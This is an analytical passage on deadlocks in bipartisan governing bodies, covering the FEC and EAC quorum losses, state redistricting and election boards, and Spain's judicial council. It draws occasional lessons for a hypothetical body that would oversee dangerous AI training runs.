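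The size of a commission's backlog is a poor guide to how long it has lacked a quorum. The FEC already had more than 300 pending cases in March 2020, after only seven months without a quorum, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The federal agency that enforces campaign finance laws can't even meet. Why?* (2020). The number of cases that will expire matters more, because the five-year limit for seeking penalties keeps running while a commission lacks a quorum. In March 2020, 90 cases were due to reach that limit within 18 months.

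The latest comparable figure is 95 cases nearing the limit. It is third-hand, from UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months*, which summarizes an Independent article that cites the New York Times. Some of the pending complaints accuse prominent people, including Trump and Elon Musk, who deny wrongdoing. If the commission lacks a quorum for long enough, the effect on those cases will be the same as a vote to drop them, but no commissioner will have had to explain why.

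People who wanted to follow the law could not get guidance either. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked in April 2026 whether she could use campaign money for childcare while voting in Congress. An official replied that the FEC could not issue advisory opinions without a quorum. Two other members of Congress, one from each party, asked for help stopping AI chatbots from giving voters false information, and Broussard wrote back that the agency "cannot proceed". She had to sign as an individual because two commissioners were too few to speak for the FEC.

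It is harder to establish whether campaigns broke the law more often. Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer who now leads a group that wants stricter enforcement, told CBS News that he saw "more boundary-pushing than we would otherwise see". Bradley Smith disagreed in NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026), saying that no decent attorney would advise a client to break the law because the commission lacked a quorum. Both are giving impressions and have a stake in the argument. Smith also points out that even a full commission would be unlikely to punish a violation from summer 2026 before that November's election.

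Private lawsuits can fill part of the gap, because complainants can still sue the FEC over its delay and, if it then fails to act, sue the alleged offender. When Senate Majority PAC, which supports Democratic candidates, sued over a delay, government lawyers filed the two-page *Defendant Federal Election Commission's Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026), which stated that the agency could not authorize a defense without four votes. Under Project Ripcord, the FEC went undefended only if three Democratic commissioners refused to defend it. The lack of a quorum now has the same effect automatically, at least for complainants who can afford to sue.

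### What staff can do, and what two Democrats cannot

Much of the agency's daily work needs no vote from the commissioners. Broussard (2026), in *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary*, and the FEC's inspector general, who audits the agency from within, describe what continues. Staff can still:

- collect, review and publish campaign finance reports;
- answer questions about reporting and run training sessions;
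- accept complaints and replies, and draft recommendations for future commissioners;
- carry on with investigations and lawsuits that the commissioners had already authorized.

The remaining commissioners also have some authority under an internal rule, Directive 10, which their predecessors amended in December 2007, when they expected the first gap. It lists 20 kinds of business that fewer than four members may conduct, such as approving contracts, budget estimates and acting appointments. But a majority drawn entirely from one party does not count. The rule treats members "aligned for the purpose of nomination by the President" in the same way, which appears to cover an independent who holds a party's seat, as Steven Walther did.

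In 2008 this rule caused little trouble, because one member of each party remained. Since Trainor left, the two Democrats cannot satisfy it by themselves. The FEC Office of the Inspector General's *Management and Performance Challenges Facing the FEC for FY 2026* (2025) warns that the two cannot hire permanent senior staff or adopt agency-wide policies. The inspector general asks for at least one member from the other party if four commissioners are not available.

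By late 2026 the FEC had vacancies in 12 critical senior posts, according to UA.News. An attempted hack also took its electronic filing system offline for two days shortly before the midterm elections. These problems had causes besides the missing quorum. The FEC was already running software that was 20 to 30 years old, and 52 employees had left or were about to leave between October 2024 and December 2025, many of them under government-wide programs to cut staff.

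Directive 10 prevents two members of one party from running the agency by themselves. But if all of one party's members leave, it also prevents the other party's members from handling even routine administration. A keyholder body would need to decide which routine tasks, such as replacing a faulty device, should require agreement between the parties.

### Two Republicans instead of a pair

Trump took more than nine months to name anyone who could restore the quorum. On February 11, 2026, he nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, for the seats that Trainor and Dickerson had left, according to Perkins Coie's *Federal Election Commission Poised to Regain Quorum* (2026).

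The Senate has customarily paired Democratic and Republican nominees to the FEC, so that each party has a reason to confirm the other's candidate and neither gains an advantage by filling its seats first. In a letter from the Office of Senator Padilla (2026), eight Democratic senators complained that Trump had abandoned this custom. Their leader had submitted a Democratic candidate months earlier at the White House's invitation, but they understood that the administration had not vetted that person. They also objected that Trump had created the Democratic vacancy himself.

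The custom of confirming one nominee from each party together had already weakened, since the Senate confirmed Trainor in 2020 without a Democratic partner. Republicans had held three of the four seats that were empty in 2026, so adding one member from each party would have given the FEC three Democrats and one Republican. Trump's two Republican nominees would instead give it two Democrats and two Republicans. Filling all four vacancies would have restored the even split, but that required Trump to replace the Democrat he had fired.

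Broussard and Lindenbaum welcomed the nominations all the same. Under the four-vote rule, two Republicans could decide nothing without them.

The Senate was slow to act, although Republicans controlled it. NOTUS found that the median FEC nominee of the past 25 years had waited 91 days for confirmation. Stow and Woodson waited nine months just for a hearing. In April someone familiar with the committee's work blamed unfinished paperwork.

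The midterm elections then gave Republicans a deadline, because Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027 (Los Angeles Times, *Republicans scramble to add third Trump nominee to the FCC*, 2026). Former Republican commissioners urged the Senate majority leader to hurry, warning that Democrats could otherwise block the nominees "indefinitely" (Greenwood, *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*, 2026). The Senate Rules Committee held its hearing in November and voted along party lines on December 1 to send both nominations to the full Senate. The full Senate had not yet voted on December 2, when Greenwood published *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026).

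### Members who stay after their terms end

FEC commissioners serve a single six-year term, but the law lets them stay, with full powers, until a successor takes office. Weintraub remained for 18 years after her term expired. Broussard's term ended in April 2023, so, without this holdover rule, Lindenbaum would have been the only commissioner left by the end of 2025.

The rule keeps a president from emptying the commission by waiting for terms to end, but it does not require members to stay. Dickerson could lawfully have remained after April 30, 2025, which would have preserved the FEC's quorum, but he chose to leave. The rule also does not help when a president fires a member or a member resigns mid-term.

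Letting members stay after their terms end also makes it easier to put off finding successors. If a seat became vacant on the day a term ended, the president and the Senate would see the commission losing members on a known schedule. Because members can stay, seats remain filled for years, and then several members may leave within months. Two FEC terms are scheduled to end every other April, but the commission lost three members in the first four months of 2025.

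### The Election Assistance Commission

The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) has gone without a quorum for longer than the FEC has. Congress created it in 2002, after the disputed presidential election of 2000, to help states run elections. It distributes grants, maintains a federal mail-in voter registration form, and issues voluntary guidelines for voting machines. It also accredits the laboratories that test those machines, and many states require EAC certification before officials can buy a machine.

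The Election Assistance Commission has four members, with no more than two from either party, and needs three votes to act. Either party can therefore block the other, and two vacancies leave the commission unable to act.

The Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners* (2026) records two earlier periods when the Election Assistance Commission lacked a quorum, from December 2010 to January 2015 and from March 2018 to February 2019. They total about five of the commission's first 23 years, and for more than three of those five years it had no members. The gaps delayed new guidelines for voting machines and the accreditation of laboratories, so outdated standards stayed in use.

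After the long gap, the commissioners adopted a policy for running the agency without them. Under it, staff may continue tasks the commissioners have already delegated, but only commissioners can change the voting-machine guidelines or the registration form.

The Election Assistance Commission's current lack of a quorum began on July 9, 2026. One Republican member, Donald Palmer, had resigned in April, so the three remaining members already had to agree unanimously to act. Trump then dismissed both Democrats, Thomas Hicks and Benjamin Hovland, by email. Accounts differ on the last Republican, Christy McCormick. Votebeat, a nonprofit newsroom that covers elections, reported that Trump had fired all three and that she "was allowed to resign". NHPR's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission* (2026) says only that she resigned. The Congressional Research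 Service describes all three as "effectively removed". The commission still had no members on September 1.

Removing every member of the Election Assistance Commission did not give Trump control of it. In March 2025 he ordered the commission to require documentary proof of citizenship on the federal registration form, and judges blocked the main parts of that order. Even if he wins in court, nobody has authority to change the form under the agency's own policy. Dismissing one member would have been enough to stop the commission from acting, but to get it to act he needs three confirmed members, and the party cap means at least one can't be a Republican.

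Trump could nominate Democrats of his own choosing, subject to Senate confirmation, and may be able to find a cooperative one. The law provides for leaders of both parties in Congress to recommend candidates, but Rick Hasen, an election law professor, told Votebeat that the practice of agreeing on nominees with them is "more a custom than something that's in the statute".

### Whether election bodies escape the *Slaughter* ruling

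The White House cited *Trump v. Slaughter* in explaining the dismissals. Hasen considers it an open question whether that ruling covers the FEC and the EAC, because no court has decided whether "political entities created with bipartisan balance" might deserve an exception like the one for the Federal Reserve. Weintraub could have sued to test this but did not.

An argument for an exception would start from what these bodies do. A president has an interest in the FTC's cases, but he and his party compete in the elections that the FEC regulates.

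That explains why Congress wanted party balance, but it doesn't show that the Constitution allows Congress to protect the members from removal. The Supreme Court has declined to treat party balance as a reason to distinguish between agencies, and neither election body, unlike the Federal Reserve, has a founding-era predecessor. The FEC's statute has never had a clause protecting its members from removal, so a court would have to infer that protection before it could ask whether the Constitution permits it. Justice Neil Gorsuch observed in a concurrence quoted by Executive Functions that the lack of such a clause had "generally proved no bar" to the FEC's independence until now.

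The EAC's members might have a somewhat better case, because they mostly handle grants and voluntary standards and do little enforcement against private parties, which the *Slaughter* majority classed as executive power.

### Who can take away a quorum

The president, the Senate and the members themselves can each leave a commission without a quorum. The president can fire members or fail to nominate replacements. The Senate can ignore a nomination, as it did with Trainor's for more than two years. Members can resign, and a single resignation ends the quorum when a commission has only the minimum number of members, as the FEC did after Trainor arrived in 2020.

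Restoring a quorum is harder because the president must nominate commissioners and the Senate must confirm them, which helps explain why gaps last so long. By the spring of 2026, the FEC had lacked a quorum for about 41 percent of Trump's time in office across both terms, according to NOTUS.

Three FEC commissioners can block a case by voting no, and they could also stop the whole commission by resigning together. They would lose their seats and their say in future cases, but that would matter little to commissioners who wanted the agency to do nothing. Nothing indicates that the Republicans who left in 2025 planned to stop the commission this way. If a keyholder body had to order dangerous computing jobs to stop, members who wanted the jobs to continue could use the same tactic.

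If the Senate confirms Stow and Woodson, the FEC will have exactly four members, so every decision will need all of them and any departure will end the quorum again. Cooksey told NOTUS that commissioners who go back to using deadlocks to push cases into court run "a significant risk that they're going to be fired by the president". Firing one of the four would also shut down enforcement against everyone else.

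## State redistricting and election boards: neutral members and outside tie-breakers

The FEC has no seat for a member both parties accept as neutral, and no outsider can break a tie among its commissioners. Some US states have tried adding a neutral member or an outside tie-breaker to the bodies that run elections or draw electoral districts. States redraw their districts every ten years, after the census, and whoever draws the lines can win extra seats for a party by packing the other side's voters into a few districts or spreading them thinly over many. Redistricting commissions are meant to prevent this practice, called gerrymandering.

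| Body | Members | Votes needed | If members cannot agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Citizens Redistricting Commission | 5 Democrats, 5 Republicans, 4 of neither party | 9 for a final map, including 3 from each group | State supreme court appoints experts to draw the map |
| Virginia Redistricting Commission | 8 Democrats, 8 Republicans | 6 of the 8 legislators and 6 of the 8 citizens | State supreme court draws the map |
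| Michigan Board of State Canvassers | 2 Democrats, 2 Republicans | A majority, with at least 1 from each party | Nothing is certified unless a court orders it |
| Wisconsin Elections Commission | 3 Democrats, 3 Republicans | 4 | Existing arrangements continue |

### California's lottery

California voters took state districts away from the legislature in 2008 and congressional districts in 2010. No politician appoints the people who now draw them. The selection law, which the California Citizens Redistricting Commission (2011) published on its website, works in stages:

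1. Voters apply. They must have kept the same party registration, or none, for five years and have voted in two of the last three statewide general elections. Recent political jobs disqualify them.
2. Three state auditors choose 60 finalists, 20 from each of the two largest parties and 20 from neither.
3. The four party leaders in the legislature may each strike two names from each group of 20, which leaves at least 12 per group.
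4. The State Auditor draws eight names at random: three Democrats, three Republicans and two people of neither party.
5. Those eight choose six more from the remaining finalists, two from each group. Five of the eight must approve the choice, including two from each party and one of the neutral members.

The five-year rule keeps out partisans who leave their party shortly before applying for a neutral seat. It doesn't exclude someone who has always voted for one party but never registered with it. The strikes and the lottery help with this. Suppose 12 finalists of neither party remain and three of them secretly favor party A. The chance that the lottery gives the first two neutral seats to people from this group of three is 3/12 × 2/11, or about 4.5 percent. If a governor chose the members instead and knew who the three were, he or she could appoint two of them every time.

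Commissioners also have less to gain from pleasing a party. According to the Brennan Center, they cannot run for office for ten years after drawing the lines, and for five years they cannot take appointed public office, join the legislature's paid staff or register as lobbyists.

### Nine votes, and three from each group

California's commission needs nine of its 14 votes for any official action. If that were the only rule, six members could block a map. Each party has five members, so it would need a neutral member's help to block one. A party that won over all four neutral members would have exactly nine votes and could pass a map against the other party's united opposition. The two parties together have ten votes, so they could also pass a map without the neutral members.

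For final maps, however, the nine votes must include three from each party and three from the neutral group. The text of the 2008 initiative, which the California Attorney General published, already contained this rule. Three of a party's five members can block a map, because that leaves only two to support it. Two of the four neutral members can also block one, so a map can fail with 12 votes in favor. The nine-vote total adds no further requirement, since three votes from each of the three groups already make nine.

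California thus gave up one of the main advantages of neutral seats, their ability to prevent capture by one party without giving the other a veto. In return, each party knows that nobody can impose a map on it by winning over the neutral members.

The commission has nevertheless finished its maps after both the 2010 and 2020 censuses. Its 2011 congressional map passed by 12 votes to 2, but both opponents were Republicans, so it had only the required minimum of three Republican votes. One more Republican vote against it would have sent the map to the state supreme court. Republican critics then forced a referendum on the state Senate map, which voters upheld in 2012.

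Some evidence suggests that how commissioners are chosen matters more than whether a state has a commission. SCOCAblog's *California knows how to avoid partisan gerrymandering* tested the maps drawn after the 2020 census for partisan bias, using a standard from the proposed Freedom to Vote Act. It found that 70 percent of the maps from politically appointed commissions favored one party, compared with 41 percent of the maps from legislatures. Independent commissions did better than either. But the comparison covers only seven states with politically appointed commissions, and states that choose independent commissions may differ in other ways that make fair maps easier to agree on.

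### Virginia's sixteen partisans

Virginia's voters approved a redistricting commission by about two to one in 2020. According to the Virginia Public Access Project's *2021 Redistricting Timeline*, it had eight legislators and eight citizens whom legislators had nominated, with each group split evenly between the two parties. The commission had no neutral members. A map needed six votes from each group, so three members of either group could block it.

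UVA Today's *Q&A* explains that the state legislature could then approve or reject the commission's map but not change it. If the process failed at either stage, the Supreme Court of Virginia would take over. IVN's *Despite Reform Gains, Partisan Interests Still Largely Control Redistricting Process* warned in 2020 that the high threshold risked this outcome, and described the court as "dominated by conservatives".

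The members hired separate lawyers and a separate mapmaker for each party. The two sides got different advice, especially about how the maps should account for race, and each kept working from its own drafts. In October 2021 the Democrats offered to start from the Republican map for the lower house and the Democratic map for the state Senate. All eight Republicans refused, according to the Richmond Free Press, and proposed keeping both sides' maps under consideration, which the Democrats rejected. Three Democrats then walked out. Democracy Docket's *Virginia Redistricting Commission Fails To Approve Legislative Maps* reports that their departure left the meeting without a quorum and made the commission miss its deadline.

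The commissioners also failed to agree on congressional districts. Cardinal News reports that they could not agree on which draft to show the public, and that motions for two different maps failed on 8–8 party-line votes. They gave up without voting on a final plan.

On November 19, 2021, the Supreme Court of Virginia then appointed two experts, Sean Trende from a list of Republican nominees and Bernard Grofman from a Democratic one (*Redistricting Appointment Order*, 2021). By December 27 the two had produced a single set of maps, presented in a joint memo (Grofman and Trende, *Redistricting maps*, 2021), and the court adopted the maps the next day.

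Two people nominated by rival parties therefore finished in under six weeks a job that 16 others had failed to finish in three months. It helped that they answered to the court once appointed, had instructions to produce one map together, and had no seats to protect. They deliberately ignored where legislators lived, and half of the 140 state legislators ended up sharing a district with a colleague. Analysts thought the result was fair. *Scott v. McDougle* (Kelsey, 2026), a later ruling by the same court, cites an overall "A" grade from the Princeton Gerrymandering Project.

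### Whether a known fallback discourages agreement

Virginia's commissioners knew that a court would draw the maps if they failed. This may have made them less willing to compromise, because a party has no reason to accept a deal worse than what it expects from the court.

Suppose that party A expects to win *a* seats under a court's map, while party B expects party A to win *b*. Going to court also has costs, such as delay and risk, which are worth *j* seats to party A and *k* seats to party B. Party A will accept any deal that gives it at least *a* − *j* seats. Party B will accept any deal that gives party A at most *b* + *k*. Some deal can satisfy both only if:

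a − b ≤ j + k

If the parties have the same expectations of the court, *a* equals *b* and a deal is possible. This is true even if the court is biased, since both sides will expect a deal that leans the same way. Talks fail when each party expects to do better in court than its rival thinks it will, and the costs of going to court are too small to outweigh the difference.

In Virginia, some Democrats suspected that Republicans trusted the court and so were not negotiating in good faith, according to The Virginia Star's *Poised to Miss First Deadline, Virginia Redistricting Commission Collapses* (2021). The Virginia Public Access Project's *Commission Adjourns with No Maps* (2021) notes that a Republican-controlled legislature had chosen most of the justices. This could explain why Republicans bargained hard, but it can't fully explain the deadlock, because Democrats who expected an unfavorable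 map from the court should have been ready to offer more to avoid it. Democrats may have been less worried than they sounded, because Democratic legislators had written the law that made the court hire an expert from each side.

Other explanations concern the commission itself. William Stanley, a Republican state senator on the commission, told CNN in a report carried by KTVZ that the legislators would have reached a deal, but the citizen members were not prepared for the long hours of bargaining. Critics cited in Democracy Docket's *Redistricting Rundown* blamed the lack of independent members and of a tie-breaker.

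California's fallback is almost the same as Virginia's, yet its commissioners have agreed twice, so the prospect of a court-drawn map doesn't by itself prevent agreement. The type of member probably matters more. A citizen chosen by lottery has less reason than a legislator seeking re-election to care what a party expects from a judge.

New York's fallback was worse because it favored one side. KTVZ also reports that the state's commission sent the legislature competing Democratic and Republican maps and then failed to submit a second recommendation. That let the Democratic-controlled legislature draw its own map, which a state court threw out as a gerrymander. Democrats on the commission had little to lose from a deadlock, at least until the court ruled. Wice and Benedict (2024), in *New York Redistricting*, call the whole process "unworkable".

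If Connecticut's usual redistricting process fails, legislative leaders appoint a backup commission of eight, and those eight choose a ninth member (Ballotpedia's *Backup redistricting commissions*). Neither party can be sure of the ninth member's vote, which gives both a reason to settle. But if the eight divide evenly, they could deadlock over whom to choose.

A fallback can also produce a better result than an agreement would have. Virginia's legislators might eventually have compromised on maps that protected incumbents of both parties, and those maps would probably have been worse for voters than the court's.

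### Michigan's tie over the spaces between words

Michigan's Board of State Canvassers decides whether petitions for ballot measures meet the legal requirements. In August 2022 it considered two proposals to amend the state constitution, one to protect abortion rights and one to expand voting rights. The board split 2–2 on both, with the Republicans opposed. Without a majority, neither proposal could go on the ballot.

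The two Republicans objected to the abortion petition because some of its words had too little space between them. The complaint about the voting petition was that its sponsors had not listed every part of the constitution it would affect. Sponsors of both measures asked the Michigan Supreme Court to step in. About a week after the deadlock, hours before the state's deadline, the court directed the board to certify them (Courthouse News). The board did so 4–0 the next morning, and voters approved both measures that November.

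The court could break this tie without making a political decision. *High court orders abortion, voting rights proposals on Nov. 8 ballot* explains that the canvassers may examine only a petition's form, content and signatures. They must certify any petition that meets the requirements. The abortion petition had all its words, in the right order and in the required type size. Courts can order officials to carry out such a duty by issuing a writ of mandamus.

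A tie over a question of judgement, such as whether a complaint deserves an investigation or where a district boundary should run, is harder for a judge to resolve. No statute contains the answer, so a judge who supplied one would be doing the officials' job. Courts often order a body to decide by a certain date but rarely tell it what to decide. Federal judges have refused even to review FEC dismissals that rest on prosecutorial discretion. Virginia's court drew district lines only because the state constitution gave it that task.

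The distinction is not always clear. The Michigan court divided 5–2 over the abortion petition, according to PBS NewsHour's *Voters in Michigan will decide whether to protect abortion this November*, so two justices did not find the answer obvious. Tony Daunt, one of the Republican canvassers, told the Metro Times that the process was meant to be adversarial and added, "When there is disagreement, we have a deadlock."

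He has a point, since an even split on such a board stops either party from certifying a petition that doesn't qualify. A party also gains little by blocking a valid petition if a court can correct the refusal in time. But if the Michigan justices had taken a few more days, the tie would have kept both measures off the ballot.

A keyholder body would face both procedural questions and questions of judgment. If its members had to confirm that a developer had filed certain test results before a training run, a court could order reluctant members to sign. But if they had to judge whether the run was safe enough, a court would have no clear rule to apply, and a tie would probably stand.

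### Wisconsin's retired judges

Wisconsin went further than California and filled every seat on its election board with neutral members for eight years. In 2001 and 2002 a scandal over illegal campaigning by legislative staff led to the criminal prosecution of five legislative leaders from both parties. Critics also blamed the state's elections and ethics boards, whose partisan members had let the practice continue. In 2007 legislators voted almost unanimously to replace both boards with a Government Accountability Board of six retired judges (Common Cause Wisconsin's *The future of free and fair elections in Wisconsin*). The judges could not take part in party politics, and no party had a veto.

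The board had a good reputation among specialists. Madison365's *GAB's Obituary* quotes the election-law scholar Daniel Tokaji calling it "the best American model". That was his opinion of the design, and nobody seems to have measured whether the board made better decisions than its partisan predecessors or successors.

Wisconsin's nonpartisan elections board lost Republican support after it approved an investigation into whether Governor Scott Walker, a Republican, had illegally coordinated with conservative groups during a 2012 recall election. The state supreme court ruled in 2015 that the investigation was unconstitutional (FOX6's *Wisconsin's nonpartisan elections board in final days, officially disbanding Thursday*). Republican leaders also complained about the board's changes to ballots, according to WUWM (2016). The Republican-controlled legislature voted to abolish the board, which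 disbanded in June 2016.

People still disagree about whether the board deserved this. The Associated Press' *Madison Matters* left open whether the board was a failed experiment or was so successful that it became a target. The court's ruling gives the Republican complaint some weight. But any board that enforced the law against the governing party would almost certainly have upset it at some point.

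The board was politically vulnerable because none of its members belonged to a party that would defend it. In 2007 both parties had just seen leaders prosecuted and wanted to appear honest. Eight years later one party controlled the state government and had a grievance, while the other had too few votes to save the board. Retired judges are harder to capture than party appointees, but a legislature may still be able to abolish their jobs.

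Two partisan commissions replaced the board, one for elections and one for ethics. Legislative leaders of both parties choose most of the elections commission's six members, and some of those leaders had pushed to abolish the old board (Wisconsin Radio Network's *Common Cause* (2016)). There seems to be no published count of how often the commission deadlocks, so its record is hard to compare with the FEC's.

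A dispute in June 2023 shows how the commission's members can use the four-vote rule. The term of its chief administrator, Meagan Wolfe, was about to end. The three Republicans voted to reappoint her, which would have sent her name to the state Senate, where the Republican majority was likely to reject it. The three Democrats wanted her to stay, so they abstained. The motion got three votes, one too few, and Wolfe remained in her job after her term expired.

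Republican legislators argued that the commission had a duty to appoint an administrator. In February 2025 the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the commission had no such duty while Wolfe lawfully held the office. The Michigan justices had been able to end a deadlock because the canvassers had a clear duty to certify, but the Wisconsin court found no duty to enforce, so the deadlock continued and Wolfe remained administrator.

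### Going around the commissions since 2025

California's screening and lottery make its commission hard to capture from within, but the state's voters can still overrule it. In 2025, Texas Republicans, at President Trump's urging, drew a congressional map that could give them five more seats. California's Democratic legislature responded with a map designed to gain five seats for Democrats. The state constitution gave the commission the job of drawing congressional maps, so the legislature asked voters to amend the constitution.

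Voters approved the amendment, Proposition 50, in November 2025, less than three months after the legislature put it on the ballot. It replaced the commission's congressional map for the rest of the decade but left the commission in place to draw new lines in 2031 (Counsel Stack's *California Constitution*). The US Supreme Court allowed both the new map and the one in Texas. In the 2026 midterm elections, California's map produced the Democratic gains its supporters wanted, while Republican-led states mostly didn't get the gains they had hoped for from their maps (Gotta, *How Proposition 50 succeeded while Republican gerrymandering failed*, 2026).

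Virginia's Democrats tried something similar with an amendment that would have temporarily suspended the commission's authority and let the legislature redraw the congressional districts. The proposed map would probably have given Democrats 10 of the state's 11 seats, whereas the map Grofman and Trende drew had produced a 6–5 split. On April 21, 2026, voters approved the amendment with 51.7 percent of the vote (1,604,276 to 1,499,393).

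The Supreme Court of Virginia struck down the amendment on May 8 by four votes to three. Virginia's legislature has to pass an amendment twice, with an election for the lower house in between. Legislators first approved this one on October 31, 2025, four days before election day. By then about 40 percent of voters had cast their ballots, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court turns away Virginia Democrats seeking to reinstate new voting map* (2026). The majority held that the election had already begun, so the first vote came too late. The dissenting justices thought the election took place on election day. A week later the US Supreme Court declined to intervene, and Virginia kept its existing districts for the midterms.

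The Virginia ruling concerned only procedure, so legislators could start again and pass the same amendment on time. The requirement for two votes and an election did more to protect the commission's role than anything in the commission's design. California's amendment process has no such delay. A body whose rules are set by ordinary statute would be even easier to bypass, because a legislature could change them without voter approval.

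Voters elsewhere have not consistently sided with either commissions or legislatures. In Missouri, where the legislature had drawn a new map to unseat a Democratic congressman, opponents forced a referendum and won it 62 to 38 percent (KBIA's *Missourians reject Trump-backed congressional map by defeating Proposition A* (2026)). In Colorado, the state supreme court blocked a ballot measure that would have replaced the independent commission's map with one favoring Democrats. A conservative group then proposed Amendment 86, which would have required the commission and the court to approve any redrawing between censuses and banned changes that deliberately favor a party. Opponents argued that it would leave Colorado unable to respond to Republican maps in other states (CBS News' *Colorado voters reject Amendment 86 to clarify congressional redistricting process*). Voters rejected it in November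 2026, eight years after creating the commission to keep partisan politics out of redistricting.

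## Spain and Germany: supermajority appointments and ways out of deadlock

Spain and Germany let politicians fill some of their most sensitive posts, whereas California keeps politicians out of choosing its redistricting commissioners. But the appointments require a majority so large that the main parties have to agree. Spain's parliament chooses the judicial council by a three-fifths vote, and Germany's two legislative chambers choose the judges of the constitutional court by a two-thirds vote.

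Supermajority appointment needs no definition of party membership, which would make it attractive for a keyholder body. Nobody has to establish whether an independent is independent, because parties that doubt it can vote no. But the method gives any party with enough votes a veto at the appointment stage, which it can use to keep seats empty, or to keep people in office after their terms end, for as long as that suits it.

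*Buckley v. Valeo* rules out a direct copy for US federal bodies with executive power. The nearest equivalent would be a Senate rule requiring more than a simple majority to confirm nominees, such as the sixty-vote threshold that senators removed by simple majority in 2013.

### Spain's expired council

Spain's General Council of the Judiciary appoints senior judges, including those of the Supreme Court. It has a president and 20 members, 12 judges and eight other lawyers. The members serve five-year terms and elect the president. The constitution requires parliament to choose the eight lawyers by a three-fifths majority but does not set a method for choosing the 12 judges.

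At first, judges elected the 12 themselves. Groppi writes in *Setting Standards on Judicial Councils* that this produced a council dominated by conservatives from the Supreme Court. In 1985 the Socialists, who had come to power in 1982, gave parliament the power to fill all 20 seats and kept the three-fifths requirement. The Constitutional Court accepted the change in 1986 but warned that the parties might divide the seats by quota.

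The council that parliament chose in 2013, when the conservative People's Party governed, had a conservative majority. Its term ended in December 2018, six months after the Socialist Pedro Sánchez became prime minister. The two parties had agreed on successors that November, but the deal collapsed after a message leaked in which a People's Party senator boasted that his party would control the Supreme Court's criminal chamber from behind the scenes.

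For more than five years after that, the People's Party refused to renew the council on the existing terms. Its leaders wanted judges to elect the 12 judge-members again, as European bodies recommend. They also objected to Sánchez's dealings with Catalan separatists, and in October 2022 they broke off talks because of his plan to abolish the crime of sedition. The news report *Spain's socialists and conservatives end dispute over judicial posts* attributes the refusal to the party's wish to keep its majority on the council. Principle can't have been the whole reason, since the party had left the choice of the judge-members to parliament when it had an absolute majority.

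The blockade needed only 141 votes in Congress, the lower house, where a three-fifths majority is 210 of 350 members. After the November 2019 election, the People's Party had 89 seats and Vox, a party further to the right, had 52. Together they had exactly 141, which left all the other parties combined one vote short of three-fifths.

### Who paid for the delay

The old members stayed in office, as FEC commissioners do, because parliament could not approve replacements (International IDEA's *Agreement reached to renew judicial service commission, ending five-year stalemate* (2024)). They kept all their powers at first, so a conservative majority that no longer reflected the makeup of parliament could keep appointing judges who would serve until they retired. The People's Party therefore benefited from each month without a deal.

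In October 2020 the governing parties proposed letting parliament choose the council's 12 judge-members by an absolute majority if it failed to reach three-fifths. European institutions objected that this would give one side control, and the government dropped the bill. In March 2021 parliament passed a narrower law that stopped a council whose term had expired from making senior appointments. The following year parliament restored only the council's power to choose two Constitutional Court judges, because the government wanted to fill its own two seats on the court at the same time.

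The 2021 law took away much of what the People's Party gained by waiting, but the deadlock lasted three more years. Supreme Court judges kept retiring and nobody could replace them, so close to a third of the court's posts became vacant. The council's president, Carlos Lesmes, resigned in protest in October 2022. The deadlock mainly hurt the courts and people waiting for judgments, and apparently neither party considered the harm serious enough to give in.

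In January 2024 the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, agreed to mediate. It had already recommended renewing the council first and then immediately starting to change how judge-members are appointed, and it repeated this recommendation when the talks succeeded (European Commission, 2024). The Socialists would get their renewal, and the People's Party would get a promise of reform. The two parties signed an agreement on June 25, after five months of negotiations (Catalan News, *Socialists and PP agree to renew Spain's top judicial body*, 2024).

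It is hard to say how much credit the mediator deserves. Ara's *The harsh setback for Europe that led to a PP-PSOE agreement* (2025) points to a severe report by the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, adopted four days before the deal. Sánchez had also threatened that month to take senior appointments away from the judicial council if the parties had not agreed by the end of June. That would have made continued deadlock much worse for the People's Party, so his threat may have mattered more than either European body.

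### Ten members each, and a second supermajority

The parties agreed to take ten seats each and had already settled the names (ElNacional.cat). The deal excluded current and former politicians, and 16 of the 20 members came from careers as judges or prosecutors (The Diplomat in Spain). It also required a three-fifths council vote for senior appointments. The council has 21 votes including the president's, so an appointment needs 13 and nine members can block it.

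The members took office on July 25, 2024, but did not agree on a president, Isabel Perelló, until September. They then worked through much of the backlog. The European Commission's *2025 Rule of Law Report* (2025) credits the new council with 120 senior appointments in about its first year. An evenly split body with a high threshold can evidently fill many posts, at least when there are enough for both sides to share.

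The council took longer to fill posts that both sides wanted. The Supreme Court's criminal chamber, which tries senior politicians, had no permanent president until July 2025, and the council filled the post only after the progressive candidates withdrew (El Periódico's *El CGPJ, en riesgo de bloqueo por vetos cruzados* (2026)).

The even split did not last either. Carlos Hugo Preciado, a judge proposed by the left-wing party Sumar, began voting with the ten conservatives on many questions. So did Perelló, who had arrived with a reputation as a progressive. infoLibre's *Perelló maniobra con la derecha para lograr el control de puestos clave* describes how the resulting vote of 12 to nine gave conservatives a majority on the council's main committees. Araque Conde's *Perelló y un vocal de Sumar se vuelven a unir al bloque* (2026) reports that the council chose new committees by the same margin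 in October 2026.

Twelve votes are enough for ordinary decisions but one too few for a Supreme Court appointment, and the nine remaining progressives are just enough to block one. Two members siding with the other bloc therefore gave it control of the committees but not the votes to fill the courts.

Preciado denies that he changed sides. In El Periódico's *Un vocal se revuelve contra los bloques del Consejo del Poder Judicial* (2026), he says that members owe no obedience to the parties that proposed them. He adds that 17 of the seats would be unnecessary if members had to vote in disciplined blocs.

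One seat on the criminal chamber, reserved by law for a jurist from outside the judiciary, shows how both blocs have used delay. In January 2026 there were 12 candidates, and progressives complained of leaks that portrayed one of their favorites, the law professor Silvina Bacigalupo, as the government's choice. Conservatives denied being the source. In June, *Bloquear para ganar* (Pascual, 2026), published in a left-leaning newspaper, reported that the conservatives would not fill the seat until three more judges had retired. All three had retired by November. *Los vocales 'sanchistas' del CGPJ bloquean los nombramientos en el Tribunal Supremo* (Libertad Digital, 2026), published by a right-leaning outlet and citing unnamed sources, then blamed the nine progressives for postponing every pending appointment until after the general election of November 29. It listed 15 unfilled Supreme Court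 posts.

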